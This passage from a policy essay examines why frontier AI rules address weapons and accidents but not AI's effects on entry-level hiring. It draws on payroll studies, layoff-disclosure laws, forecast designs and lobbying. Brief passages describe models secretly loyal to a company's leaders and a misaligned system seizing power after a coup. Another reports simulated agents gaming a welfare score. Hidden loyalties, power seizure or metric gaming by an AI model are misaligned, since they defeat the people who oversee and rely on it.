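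*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this argument to human influence over society as a whole. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service, and companies respond to people because they need workers and customers. If AI systems do more of the work, governments and companies depend less on people and have less reason to listen to them. Each decision to replace people with AI can make sense for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI, so a developer that waits for a model to cross a dangerous threshold might never see a reason to stop.

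Both scenarios are speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms behind them, notes that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. I think that assumption is their weakest point, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, and might vote to slow AI long before they lose their influence. Even if the scenarios are right, pre-deployment rules may be the wrong remedy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a version in which AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford basic needs, and concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed downstream, in how society integrates AI and supports people.

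Power can also shift suddenly. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which a small group could use very capable AI to take over a state. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leaders of an AI company could build models that are secretly loyal to them, including models that others later install in military equipment. Or a few officials could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves.

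A coup fits the existing approach to AI safety much better than gradual disempowerment, because it has a date and culprits, and a model has to do something identifiable to help. Davidson and colleagues can therefore propose checks that resemble current safety work, such as auditing models for secret loyalties and enforcing rules against misuse inside AI companies. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup could also lead to loss of control. People who stage a coup with AI have to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could seize power for itself.

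This may be why Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, while no company has a test for slow market dominance. Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would help with both problems. An official can count how many tax offices or hospitals depend on one company's model without having to predict a coup.

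### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), first released in August 2025 and since updated. They use anonymised records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, divide them into five groups, and compare employment in each group by age.

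Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. The first version of the study became known for a figure of 13 per cent, which came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm.

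Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. The gap among young workers comes mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, since young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

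These results have three main weaknesses:

- The trends began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. So 13 points of the fall only undid the boom, and 17 need another explanation.
- Education accounts for some of the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9. This may be too strict a control, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches.
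- The sample may be unrepresentative. From 2022 to 2024 it shows a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed fifths, whereas a large government survey shows about 2, which could be chance.

The economists Lambert and Schindler analyzed online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this with payroll data and still found a link with AI. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they are set up. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the employment gap.

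Other researchers have found part of the same pattern. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people, because people are taking longer to find work rather than losing it faster. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

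Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted an accounting job and took one in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, but her absence lowers accounting employment in the payroll data. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, though it is uncertain by how much. The evidence so far doesn't support claims of mass unemployment among graduates.

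### Asking employers about layoffs

Most of the new American laws on AI and job losses deal with layoffs, and New York was first. Employers with at least 50 full-time workers there must usually give the state 90 days' notice of a large layoff. Since March 2025, they have also had to tick a box and name the technology if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff.

By about February 2026, 162 employers had sent New York more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none had blamed AI, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

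Employers seem more willing to mention AI elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The 2026 figure was 21 per cent of all cuts. Neither this count nor the New York checkbox is reliable evidence of why jobs were cut, because a company may impress investors by attributing job cuts to AI but gets only bad publicity from ticking the box.

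New York's question about AI-related layoffs was also unclear. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory, but National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) says the legislature never amended the statute to include it. Employers may therefore wonder whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether automation must be the only cause of the layoffs.

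The state also planned little follow-up for employers who answered yes. SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* describes an early proposal under which employers who attributed layoffs to AI would have had to give workers access to training. The form that took effect left employers' existing duties unchanged. The law firm Littler complained in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* that the proposal did not explain how the state would use the data.

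Other states have since put the question into law. Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026. California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September, will apply from July 2027. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, it leaves the state's 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, but it requires the state to publish a quarterly summary of AI-related layoffs and to study how AI affects hiring.

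In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Under their bill, companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor when AI led to layoffs, and the department would publish the results. House members introduced their own version in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, said Congress needed the data to "legislate accordingly", so reports of heavy layoffs would lead at most to another bill.

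Even honest answers about layoffs would miss most of the effect economists have found. An accountancy firm that cuts its graduate intake from forty to ten has laid nobody off, so it has no layoff notice to file. To address this, one New York bill from early 2026 would make larger companies report the positions they leave unfilled because of AI.

In June the New York legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Unions and the bill's sponsors were still asking Governor Hochul to sign it in late August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026), and legislators were still pressing her in September (*New York lawmakers push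 Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

A tougher New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would apply to employers that use AI to eliminate positions or to cut working time by a quarter or more. They would owe the affected workers 90 days of continued work or pay, or a place in a retraining programme, but would still owe nothing to people they never hired. Wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day.

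### Union contracts and data-centre campaigns

Unions have negotiated firmer terms than legislators have passed. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from making writers use AI or paying them less by treating an AI draft as a writer's work. The same year, the Las Vegas hotel workers' union won training, advance notice of technology that affects jobs, and severance pay for members whose jobs the technology eliminates.

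The hotel contract is a kind of pre-deployment rule for the workplace, because the employer has to act before it installs the system and an arbitrator can enforce the terms. But only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and a contract mainly protects people who already have the job. The AI developer isn't a party to the hotel contract.

Communities have had more success opposing the data centres that run AI. Local activism in the Netherlands and Chile led to pauses in data centre construction, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In Indiana, the Citizens Action Coalition called in 2024 for a moratorium on very large new data centres, citing their use of resources and their costs to nearby communities. In Memphis, a local group has opposed pollution from a data centre that Elon Musk's company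 xAI built near historically Black neighbourhoods, where rates of cancer and asthma were already high.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute recommended more campaigns of this kind. It argued that the best-known warnings about AI, on bias and human extinction, often seem remote from people's material lives, while a data centre affects the water supply and utility bills of conservative and progressive voters alike.

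Campaigns against data centres gave people with broad grievances about AI a specific target. A data centre has an address and usually needs local permission, so residents can stop it before it is built, much as a federal project gives officials something specific to study under the National Environmental Policy Act. But an accountancy firm in a town that rejects a data centre can still use a model that runs in another state. If enough towns refuse, computing might become scarcer and employers might adopt AI more slowly, though these campaigns are mainly about water, pollution and bills.

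| Measure | When it applies | Who must act | What happens if harm is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's checkbox | Before a large layoff | Employer | The employer names the technology |
| California's SB 951 | Before a large layoff, from July 2027 | Employer and state | The state publishes totals and studies hiring |
| Hawley–Warner bill | If passed, when AI leads to layoffs | Companies and federal agencies | The Department of Labor publishes a report |
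| Las Vegas hotel contracts | Before new technology affects jobs | Employer | Members get training or severance pay |
| Data-centre campaigns | Mostly before construction | Local officials and builders | Officials can pause or refuse the project |

None of these measures gives an AI developer anything to do before it releases a model.

### Designing a duty for developers

Members of Congress have proposed impact assessments for AI several times since 2019, most prominently in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which has never passed. The bill would require companies to assess automated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to give them a job, a loan or a home. The requirement depends on a decision about a particular person rather than a change in the physical environment, so bookkeeping software that makes no such decision would be exempt, as it is from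 the employment rules in the EU AI Act.

A better design would start from what a developer knows. Before release, the company has test scores, results from early customers and a sales plan. A law could require it to use these to forecast adoption, giving a range for how many employers will use the model for each kind of work. After release, the company has records of what people use the model for, and the law could require it to share monthly totals of these uses with a labour department.

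In the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could separate automation from assistance only because Anthropic chose to publish figures on how people use Claude. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, so officials could compare its data with the usage figures.

A welfare threshold is more ambitious. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) surveys 32 laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds none with an enforceable numerical limit on harm to the economy as a whole. It proposes adding one to the EU AI Act, using a score that multiplies measures of agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so that a very low value on one measure lowers the total sharply. Governments would keep the score up by adjusting how much work AI does, how much income they redistribute, and how many people have jobs.

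The score can be misleading. In one of Kandasamy's simulations, software agents found a way to score well with high automation and little redistribution, so the proposal also needs a separate minimum for redistribution. The inputs are also uncertain. Kandasamy cites the payroll study's 13 per cent figure as a fall in young people's employment, but it was a gap relative to other workers, and the researchers no longer use it as their headline figure.

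To see how these designs would work, suppose that a developer plans to release a model in March 2027 that can do a junior accountant's work for a whole day without supervision. Employers normally hire 200,000 people a year into such jobs. The developer prepares three scenarios for the second year after release:

| Scenario | Employers that adopt the model | Cut in junior hiring at those employers | Fewer hires that year |
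|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20% | 4,000 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 18,000 |
| High | 60% | 50% | 60,000 |

The highest estimate is fifteen times the lowest, so the forecast is too uncertain to decide whether the model is good for society. It can still support a simpler but firm duty, in which the result changes the release date. Suppose the law requires 90 days' public notice before release whenever the middle estimate exceeds 10,000 lost hires a year. This developer would have to publish its forecast in December and wait, while a developer with a middle estimate of 5,000 could release at once.

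The obvious way for a company to cheat is to forecast low, so an auditor could compare the forecast with what the company has told its investors. A company whose sales plan assumes that 60 per cent of employers will buy the model can't tell the labour department to expect 10 per cent. A regulator could hold up the release until the company corrected the forecast, much as the European Commission threatened to suspend TikTok Lite's rewards programme.

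If a competitor were going to release a similar model three months later, banning this one would save at most three months of hiring, or 15,000 jobs even at the high scenario's rate. Ninety days' notice wouldn't save many jobs either, but it would give colleges and labour departments some warning.

Losing 60,000 jobs would not trigger the welfare threshold. At $60,000 each, those jobs come to $3.6 billion a year in wages, about 0.01 per cent of the American economy. Several hundred such releases together might push the country past a limit, but no single one would. Kandasamy's three levers are also mostly government powers, so a threshold makes more sense as a trigger for public spending or taxes than as a condition for releasing a model.

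The rules would then have to rely mostly on monitoring. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up slowly, and tests before deployment for those that are hard to reverse. If usage records showed by September 2027 that employers were handing accounting work to AI at the rate in the high scenario, the labour department could check payroll data for a matching fall in hiring and start paying for retraining before the next class of accountants graduated.

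This would fail if the developer had published the model's weights, because the developer would have no usage records to share. The figures would have to come from employers instead, and New York's experience suggests that a checkbox would not be enough.

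## Prediction, measurement and attribution as explanations

A state could require a developer to forecast lost hiring, give notice before release, and report afterwards how customers use its model, but none has. Perhaps lawmakers can't write advance rules for a harm that nobody can foresee, measure or trace to a responsible party. Any of these limits could explain the absence of such rules, even if nobody was careless or self-interested.

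Limits on prediction, measurement or attribution can explain a rule without justifying it. Legislators may leave out job losses because they believe nobody can forecast them, and that belief may be wrong. Even if it is right, ignorance can be a reason to find out more. We therefore need to check both whether these limits match the harms that rules actually cover and whether they are a good reason for covering only those.

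The earlier cases help with the first:

| Effect | Foreseen when the technology or project was new? | Measurable before sale or launch? | One responsible party? | Advance rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog from car exhaust | No | Yes, once chemists knew which gases mattered | No | Yes, an emissions standard |
| Spread of cities | Yes | No | No | No standard |
| Growth around the Davis interchange | Yes | Only roughly | Highway officials | Yes, an impact statement |
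| Addiction to TikTok Lite's rewards | Yes | Only roughly | TikTok | Yes, a risk assessment |
| Biological attack with AI help | Yes | The help, but not the attack | The attacker | Yes, tests before release |
| Fewer junior jobs because of AI | Yes | The skill, but not the hiring | No | No firm one |

### Foreseeing early and changing late

The best-known argument about prediction comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. He argued that when a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its social effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power and pollution, with a longer look back at the car,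 according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law article that compares his dilemma with later experience.

Applied to AI rules, the argument runs as follows:

1. A rule that applies before release can cover only harms that its drafters foresee.
2. Drafters can foresee attacks and accidents, but they can't foresee diffuse effects until many people use the technology.
3. So rules that apply before release cover attacks and accidents.

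The difficulty of prediction explains the internet case fairly well, since free classified ads were not an obvious threat to local democracy in 1996. It is a poor explanation for AI and employment. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied office automation in 1985, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe named labour displacement and monopoly as possible effects of AI in 2019. Arbel, Tokson and Lin's *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* lists unemployment and inequality first among potential future harms, ahead of military uses and threats to democracy. Nor do rules cover only harms that have already occurred, since every major set of frontier rules covers mass-casualty biological attacks with AI help, and none has happened.

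Regulators have also imposed strict controls when they knew very little. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that organisms with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, could escape and spread catastrophically. Other experts thought this implausible, and nobody could calculate a reliable probability. Researchers observed a moratorium while they assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and the catastrophe did not happen. Physicists later similarly assessed whether collisions in new particle accelerators could destroy the Earth.

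*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that control was strict in such cases because public funders already supervised the research and the scientists belonged to small, closely connected groups. The article leaves open whether the assessments were sound or humanity was lucky. Either way, poor foresight did not prevent advance control where somebody could impose it. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so in this respect it resembles the laboratories more than millions of drivers.

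A defender of the prediction argument could reply that people foresaw the kind of effect AI would have on jobs, but not its size or even its direction. A pathogen attack is bad however many people it kills, but a fall in junior hiring might come with cheaper accounting, more new businesses and better jobs elsewhere. Experts have misjudged the direction of such changes before, as when engineers expected urban freeways to revive downtowns. This reply explains well why no legislature has banned a model for threatening jobs, but not why none requires a forecast, which is one way to estimate the size and direction of the effect.

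Uncertainty alone is also a poor justification, because people draw opposite conclusions from it. Howell's AEI report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know in advance, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. It argues that rules should deal with particular uses. Arbel and colleagues also start from unknown costs and benefits, but conclude that governments should take precautions with the technology itself, including oversight before deployment.

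The choice between them depends largely on how hard it would be to correct a mistake. Collingridge held a similar view. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he never thought the dilemma insurmountable. He recommended technologies whose errors people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and he wanted societies to keep several options open and continue monitoring established technologies.

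*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) challenges three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society. They add that he never explained how to decide in advance who is affected, or how those people could influence a decision. This omission is serious for entry-level hiring, because many of the people affected are still at school.

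By Collingridge's standard, a model that runs only on its developer's computers is safer to release than one with published weights, because the developer can withdraw it. But withdrawing the model may not reverse its social effects. For example, an accountancy firm that used the model instead of hiring juniors for five years would have nobody with five years' experience to promote. This is a strong argument for monitoring hiring from the first month, but a weaker one for withholding the model.

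### Complexity

Some researchers think that AI's diffuse social effects would be hard to predict even with better information. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI and its surroundings form a complex system, in which many parts interact so that knowing the parts does not tell you how the whole will behave. One reason is feedback. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence buyers and sellers, and so change the prices it was predicting.

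A forecast of junior hiring could have the same problem. If students read that AI will eliminate 60,000 accounting jobs, fewer of them may study accounting. Firms that then struggle to find graduates may buy the model sooner, so the forecast would have helped cause the job losses it predicted.

Kolt and colleagues argue that the EU's definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, largely ignores harms that cascade unpredictably from one system to another. This criticism is fair for the period before release, when a new model has had no actual effects. It is less fair after release, because the word "actual" lets regulators count an effect that nobody predicted once it has begun.

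They conclude that governments should be ready to act early and then adjust. Border closures work best at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least, and do much less once the disease has spread. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. Kolt and colleagues also point out that existing AI laws include ways to update the rules but don't specify what information would prompt an update. For employment, the trigger could be a fall in the number of young people on payrolls in the occupations where usage records show the most automation.

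In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) makes the more radical claim that the failure of risk-based AI rules is "ontological", meaning that it comes from the nature of the system and better data would not fix it. Companies adapt to a rule, so harm moves somewhere less visible while compliance appears to improve. For example, sex-trafficking websites moved abroad after the American law of 2018.

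Exhaust standards are a counterexample. A city full of drivers is a complex system, and people responded to better cars and roads by driving more, but new cars still became far cleaner. A rule can work in a complex system if it acts on something that people's reactions don't cancel out.

Paz recommends simulating a rule before adopting it. This could expose some bad ideas with little effort, but a simulation of AI and hiring would have to assume what share of employers adopt AI. In the accounting example, plausible assumptions ranged from 10 to 60 per cent.

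Complexity does not explain why rules cover attacks but not effects on jobs, because attacks also happen in complex systems. If complexity kept harms out of the rules, cyberattacks on a power grid would be among the first harms excluded. Kolt and colleagues describe power cuts that cause internet failures, which then cause more power cuts. They also warn that a method of attacking one model may work on others with a similar design.

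### What a laboratory can measure

The measurement argument is that a regulator can enforce a duty before release only if someone can check the result by then. A laboratory can check whether a model helps with a dangerous task. But the model's effect on employment also depends on how many firms adopt it, what they pay for it, and how schools, unions and governments respond, and no one can observe these things by the day of release. This would explain why the duties cover dangerous tasks but not employment.

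Ease of measurement fits past rules better than foresight does. Regulators set a standard for exhaust gases, which were easy to measure, but not for the spread of cities, which was harder to measure. The first fine under Europe's platform law was also for faults that officials could easily verify.

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, explains why lawmakers tend to focus on harms they can measure. She finds that the United States and the EU have converged on risk regulation, which tries to identify harms in advance and reduce them. It works best on quantities, such as the amount of a toxic chemical in the environment, and can obscure harms that are harder to measure. Risk regulation also tends to assume that people will use the technology, so it looks for faults to correct. Kaminski calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. If a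 model replaces junior accountants because it is good at accounting, this approach has no fault to correct.

Other work supports the claim that tests of a model miss social effects. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that testing a general-purpose model in isolation can't adequately reveal concrete harms, because the model has no single task to test it against and customers change its behaviour when they adapt it. *CIRCLE* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI in everyday settings, contrasts a model's immediate outputs with later shifts in workflow, decision-making authority and people's skills. Most current evaluation measures only the outputs.

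Even researchers who want more study of social effects accept that some are hard to assess without knowing how a model will be used. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources. The study left out inequality, concentrated authority and wider effects on labour because these depend on how people deploy a model. It covered seven subjects that developers can often assess without that knowledge, including bias, privacy, energy consumption and the working conditions of people who label data.

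Their findings suggest that difficulty of measurement is not the whole explanation, since social effects that are fairly easy to measure can still go unreported. Developers' reporting on the seven subjects was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining for bias and environmental impact. Yet a company can report how much electricity it used to train a model without predicting anybody's behaviour. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures affected product adoption or compliance.

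A laboratory also cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose 500 million people can use a model that would help them make a pathogen. If one user in 100 million would carry out an attack, the expected number of attacks is five, and the chance of at least one is above 99 per cent. If one user in 10 billion would, the expected number is 0.05, and the chance of at least one is about 5 per cent. A test of the model's biological knowledge would give the same score in both cases. The expected number of attacks differs by a factor of 100 between the two cases, compared with a factor of 15 between the high and low forecasts of lost accounting jobs.

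Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber's observation that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. AI legislators had no better figures on terrorism, but they still covered biological attacks.

A regulator still has good reason to test models for weapons skills in particular, even without knowing how many of the 500 million users are dangerous, because one attacker is enough to cause a disaster. If a model can't help with an attack, or safeguards block that help, it contributes little to one. Regulators can't limit effects on hiring in the same way, because removing a model's skill at accounting also removes what its customers want.

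Wang and colleagues reach a similar position, although they generally want regulators to target uses and consequences. They would accept rules about a model's technical properties as a last resort if rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. Help with a biological weapon could meet these conditions. Job losses would probably fail at least the first, because governments can regulate employers.

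That still doesn't justify collecting no data. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that the most informative measure of an AI system is what happened to the people it scored, flagged or advised, and that such data do not currently exist. It recommends that auditors evaluate impacts, and predicts that developers will prevent more harm at the start if they know somebody will check the results. It would be circular for legislators to require no data because they cannot measure the effect, if they cannot measure it because nobody has to supply the data.

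Numbers can also make a political choice look technical. Kaminski describes how American regulators used a factor of 100 to convert the results of animal studies into estimates of human risk from carcinogens in food. The factor was largely a judgement about how cautious to be, though it looked scientific. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are judgements too. A legislature could likewise set a threshold of 10,000 lost hires, provided it acknowledged that the number was a judgement.

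A study can be useful without producing a number that decides anything. Kaminski distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation, including the National Environmental Policy Act, under which the study supports democratic oversight. An official can publish an uncertain forecast, and the public can object to it. However, *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that impact assessments have rarely guided decisions as their designers hoped and have sometimes become mostly procedure. The difficulty of measurement is therefore a good reason not to set a strict limit on job losses, but it does not justify doing without a study, even though a badly enforced one would probably achieve little.

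### Finding someone responsible

Legislators had a reason to choose risk regulation over lawsuits. According to Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, AI's harms tend to be systemic and difficult for a litigant to trace to a cause. It is odd, then, that the rules mostly cover harms with a traceable cause. The attribution argument offers an explanation:

1. Liability and licensing work by making an identifiable party change its conduct.
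2. Many developers and employers contribute to a diffuse effect, and each contribution is small and usually lawful.
3. If one developer held back its model, customers would buy a rival's.
4. So a rule aimed at a developer would be unfair, because others share the responsibility, or futile, because the effect would happen anyway.

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) explains why the law struggles with such effects. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A man it wrongly identifies suffers individual harm. Similar wrongs to other people of colour add up to collective harm. Everyone else, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha calls damage to that interest societal harm.

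European law relies heavily on individuals to enforce their rights. They may not know that an AI system affected them, may think the loss too small for a lawsuit, or may have consented in exchange for some benefit. Societal harm also tends to appear late and build up through repetition. Smuha describes a problem of "many hands" at three levels: the makers of a system's components, the staff of the organisation that uses the system, and the network of organisations that do the same. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, Lund likewise finds that EU rules focus on individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causality, and so miss the cumulative effects of lawful systems.

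The fall in junior hiring may not count as a harm even if its causes can be traced. Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and an employer that lawfully hires nobody may not have wronged anyone. One could argue that society has an interest in young people being able to enter the professions, and that losing this route is a societal harm. But somebody would first have to persuade a legislature that the interest deserves protection.

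The attribution argument largely fits how courts and auditors behave. Negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely economic loss, the Supreme Court excused the truck-safety agency from studying exhaust it had no power to prevent, and Brundage and colleagues leave structural risks out of their proposed audits. The argument fits statutes less well, since Congress limited car exhaust without needing to trace any illness to a particular car.

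Smuha proposes modelling AI rules on environmental law, which does not always require an individual victim. Developers would publish impact assessments, with public participation where the stakes for society are high. An independent agency would monitor AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for pollution. People could demand information about AI in public services, and challenge public decisions about it, without proving that they had suffered harm. Smuha concedes that damage to democracy is harder to measure than an oil spill, but suggests dividing abstract interests into parts that researchers can track, as indices of the rule of law do.

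The attribution argument also doesn't easily explain why rules cover misuse. Wang and colleagues note that the law is generally reluctant to blame the makers of general tools for what customers do with them. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people organise by phone. By that reasoning, a developer is no more responsible for a nerve-agent attack than for a hiring freeze, since somebody else makes the decision in both cases.

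One answer is that the developer can help prevent the attack by making the model refuse, with little disruption to anyone with a lawful purpose. This shifts the argument from who caused the harm to who can help prevent it with little disruption. A developer can't prevent job losses that way, because it would have to withhold a product that employers want. But it can easily provide information about them from records it already keeps. On this version of the argument, it makes more sense to ask the developer for a forecast of unemployment than to hold it liable.

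If only one company withholds a model, rivals will usually supply a replacement. The same applies to misuse. If four of the five leading developers block questions about nerve agents, an attacker can use the fifth developer's model. Legislators deal with this by binding every large developer, just as Congress bound every carmaker because one clean car would not have improved the air in Los Angeles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew the same lesson from their one-agent test, arguing that when a situation pushes everyone toward risk, coordinated change is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. One of their examples was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting chemicals.

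A national law can't bind every foreign developer or recall published weights, but this weakens rules on weapons as much as rules on jobs. Delaying a model's release helps more with weapons than with jobs. If a law holds back a dangerous model for three months, its developer can use the time to build better safeguards. An accounting model will be just as able to replace accountants after three months, so the delay is useful only as a warning. This is a good reason to demand less of developers about jobs than about weapons, but California, New York and Illinois demand nothing about jobs.

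## Interests, drafters and other laws as explanations

California, New York and Illinois could easily have asked developers to forecast job losses. Politics may explain why they did not. Companies may have lobbied against broader rules, or the people who drafted the rules may have known more about weapons than about the labor market. Legislators may also have had a good reason to leave jobs and market power to other laws.

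### Small groups, large groups and the cost of a rule

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones, even when the large group has more at stake. Suppose a law would cost each of five AI developers $20 million a year, and a $5 million lobbying campaign would defeat it. Any one developer would save money even if it paid for the whole campaign.

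Suppose the same law would be worth $1,000 a year to each of 200,000 graduates. Their total benefit would be $200 million, twice what the law costs the developers, and they could match the campaign's spending by giving $25 each. But a graduate who gives nothing still gets her $1,000 if the law passes, and her $25 hardly changes the chance that it will. Many of the 200,000 are also still at school and don't know that they will one day look for accounting work.

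Olson thought that large groups do organise, but mainly when they can compel people to contribute or can offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as a union's legal help. Otherwise their interests may go unrepresented. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Europe's data protection law. It cites an estimate that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent, a cost that firms can see and lobby against. The benefits to privacy don't appear in anyone's accounts, so they attract much less lobbying.

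The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on this idea by asking who pays for a rule as well as who gains from it. His grid has four kinds of politics, and AI measures fall into all of them:

| | A few people gain | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: copyright owners against AI developers | Entrepreneurial politics: tests for help with weapons, or forecasts of job losses |
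| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics: a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI's work | Majoritarian politics: retraining paid for from general taxes |

Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest kind for reformers, because the few people a law burdens will fight it and the many it benefits will barely notice. Wilson thought such laws needed a skilled campaigner who could turn a scandal or crisis into public pressure. One of his examples was Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety.

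Weapons tests and job forecasts fall in the same cell of the grid, so the grid alone can't explain why legislatures required the tests but not the forecasts. Developers' financial interests may explain the difference. A developer loses few customers by refusing to help with nerve agents, but doing an accountant's work is part of what it sells. A job forecast costs little to write, but unions and legislators could use its figures to demand a tax or a delay.

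### Lobbying over the EU Code

The best-documented lobbying on frontier rules concerns the EU Code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and left the provisions on it rather vague. The Code therefore had to supply much of the detail.

The Commission invited model developers to dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said they never received the minutes. In the general meetings, these organisations had to submit questions beforehand and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups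 got their own workshop only after the third draft.

Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The shared wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, since the experts had a legal argument for it. Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed developers.

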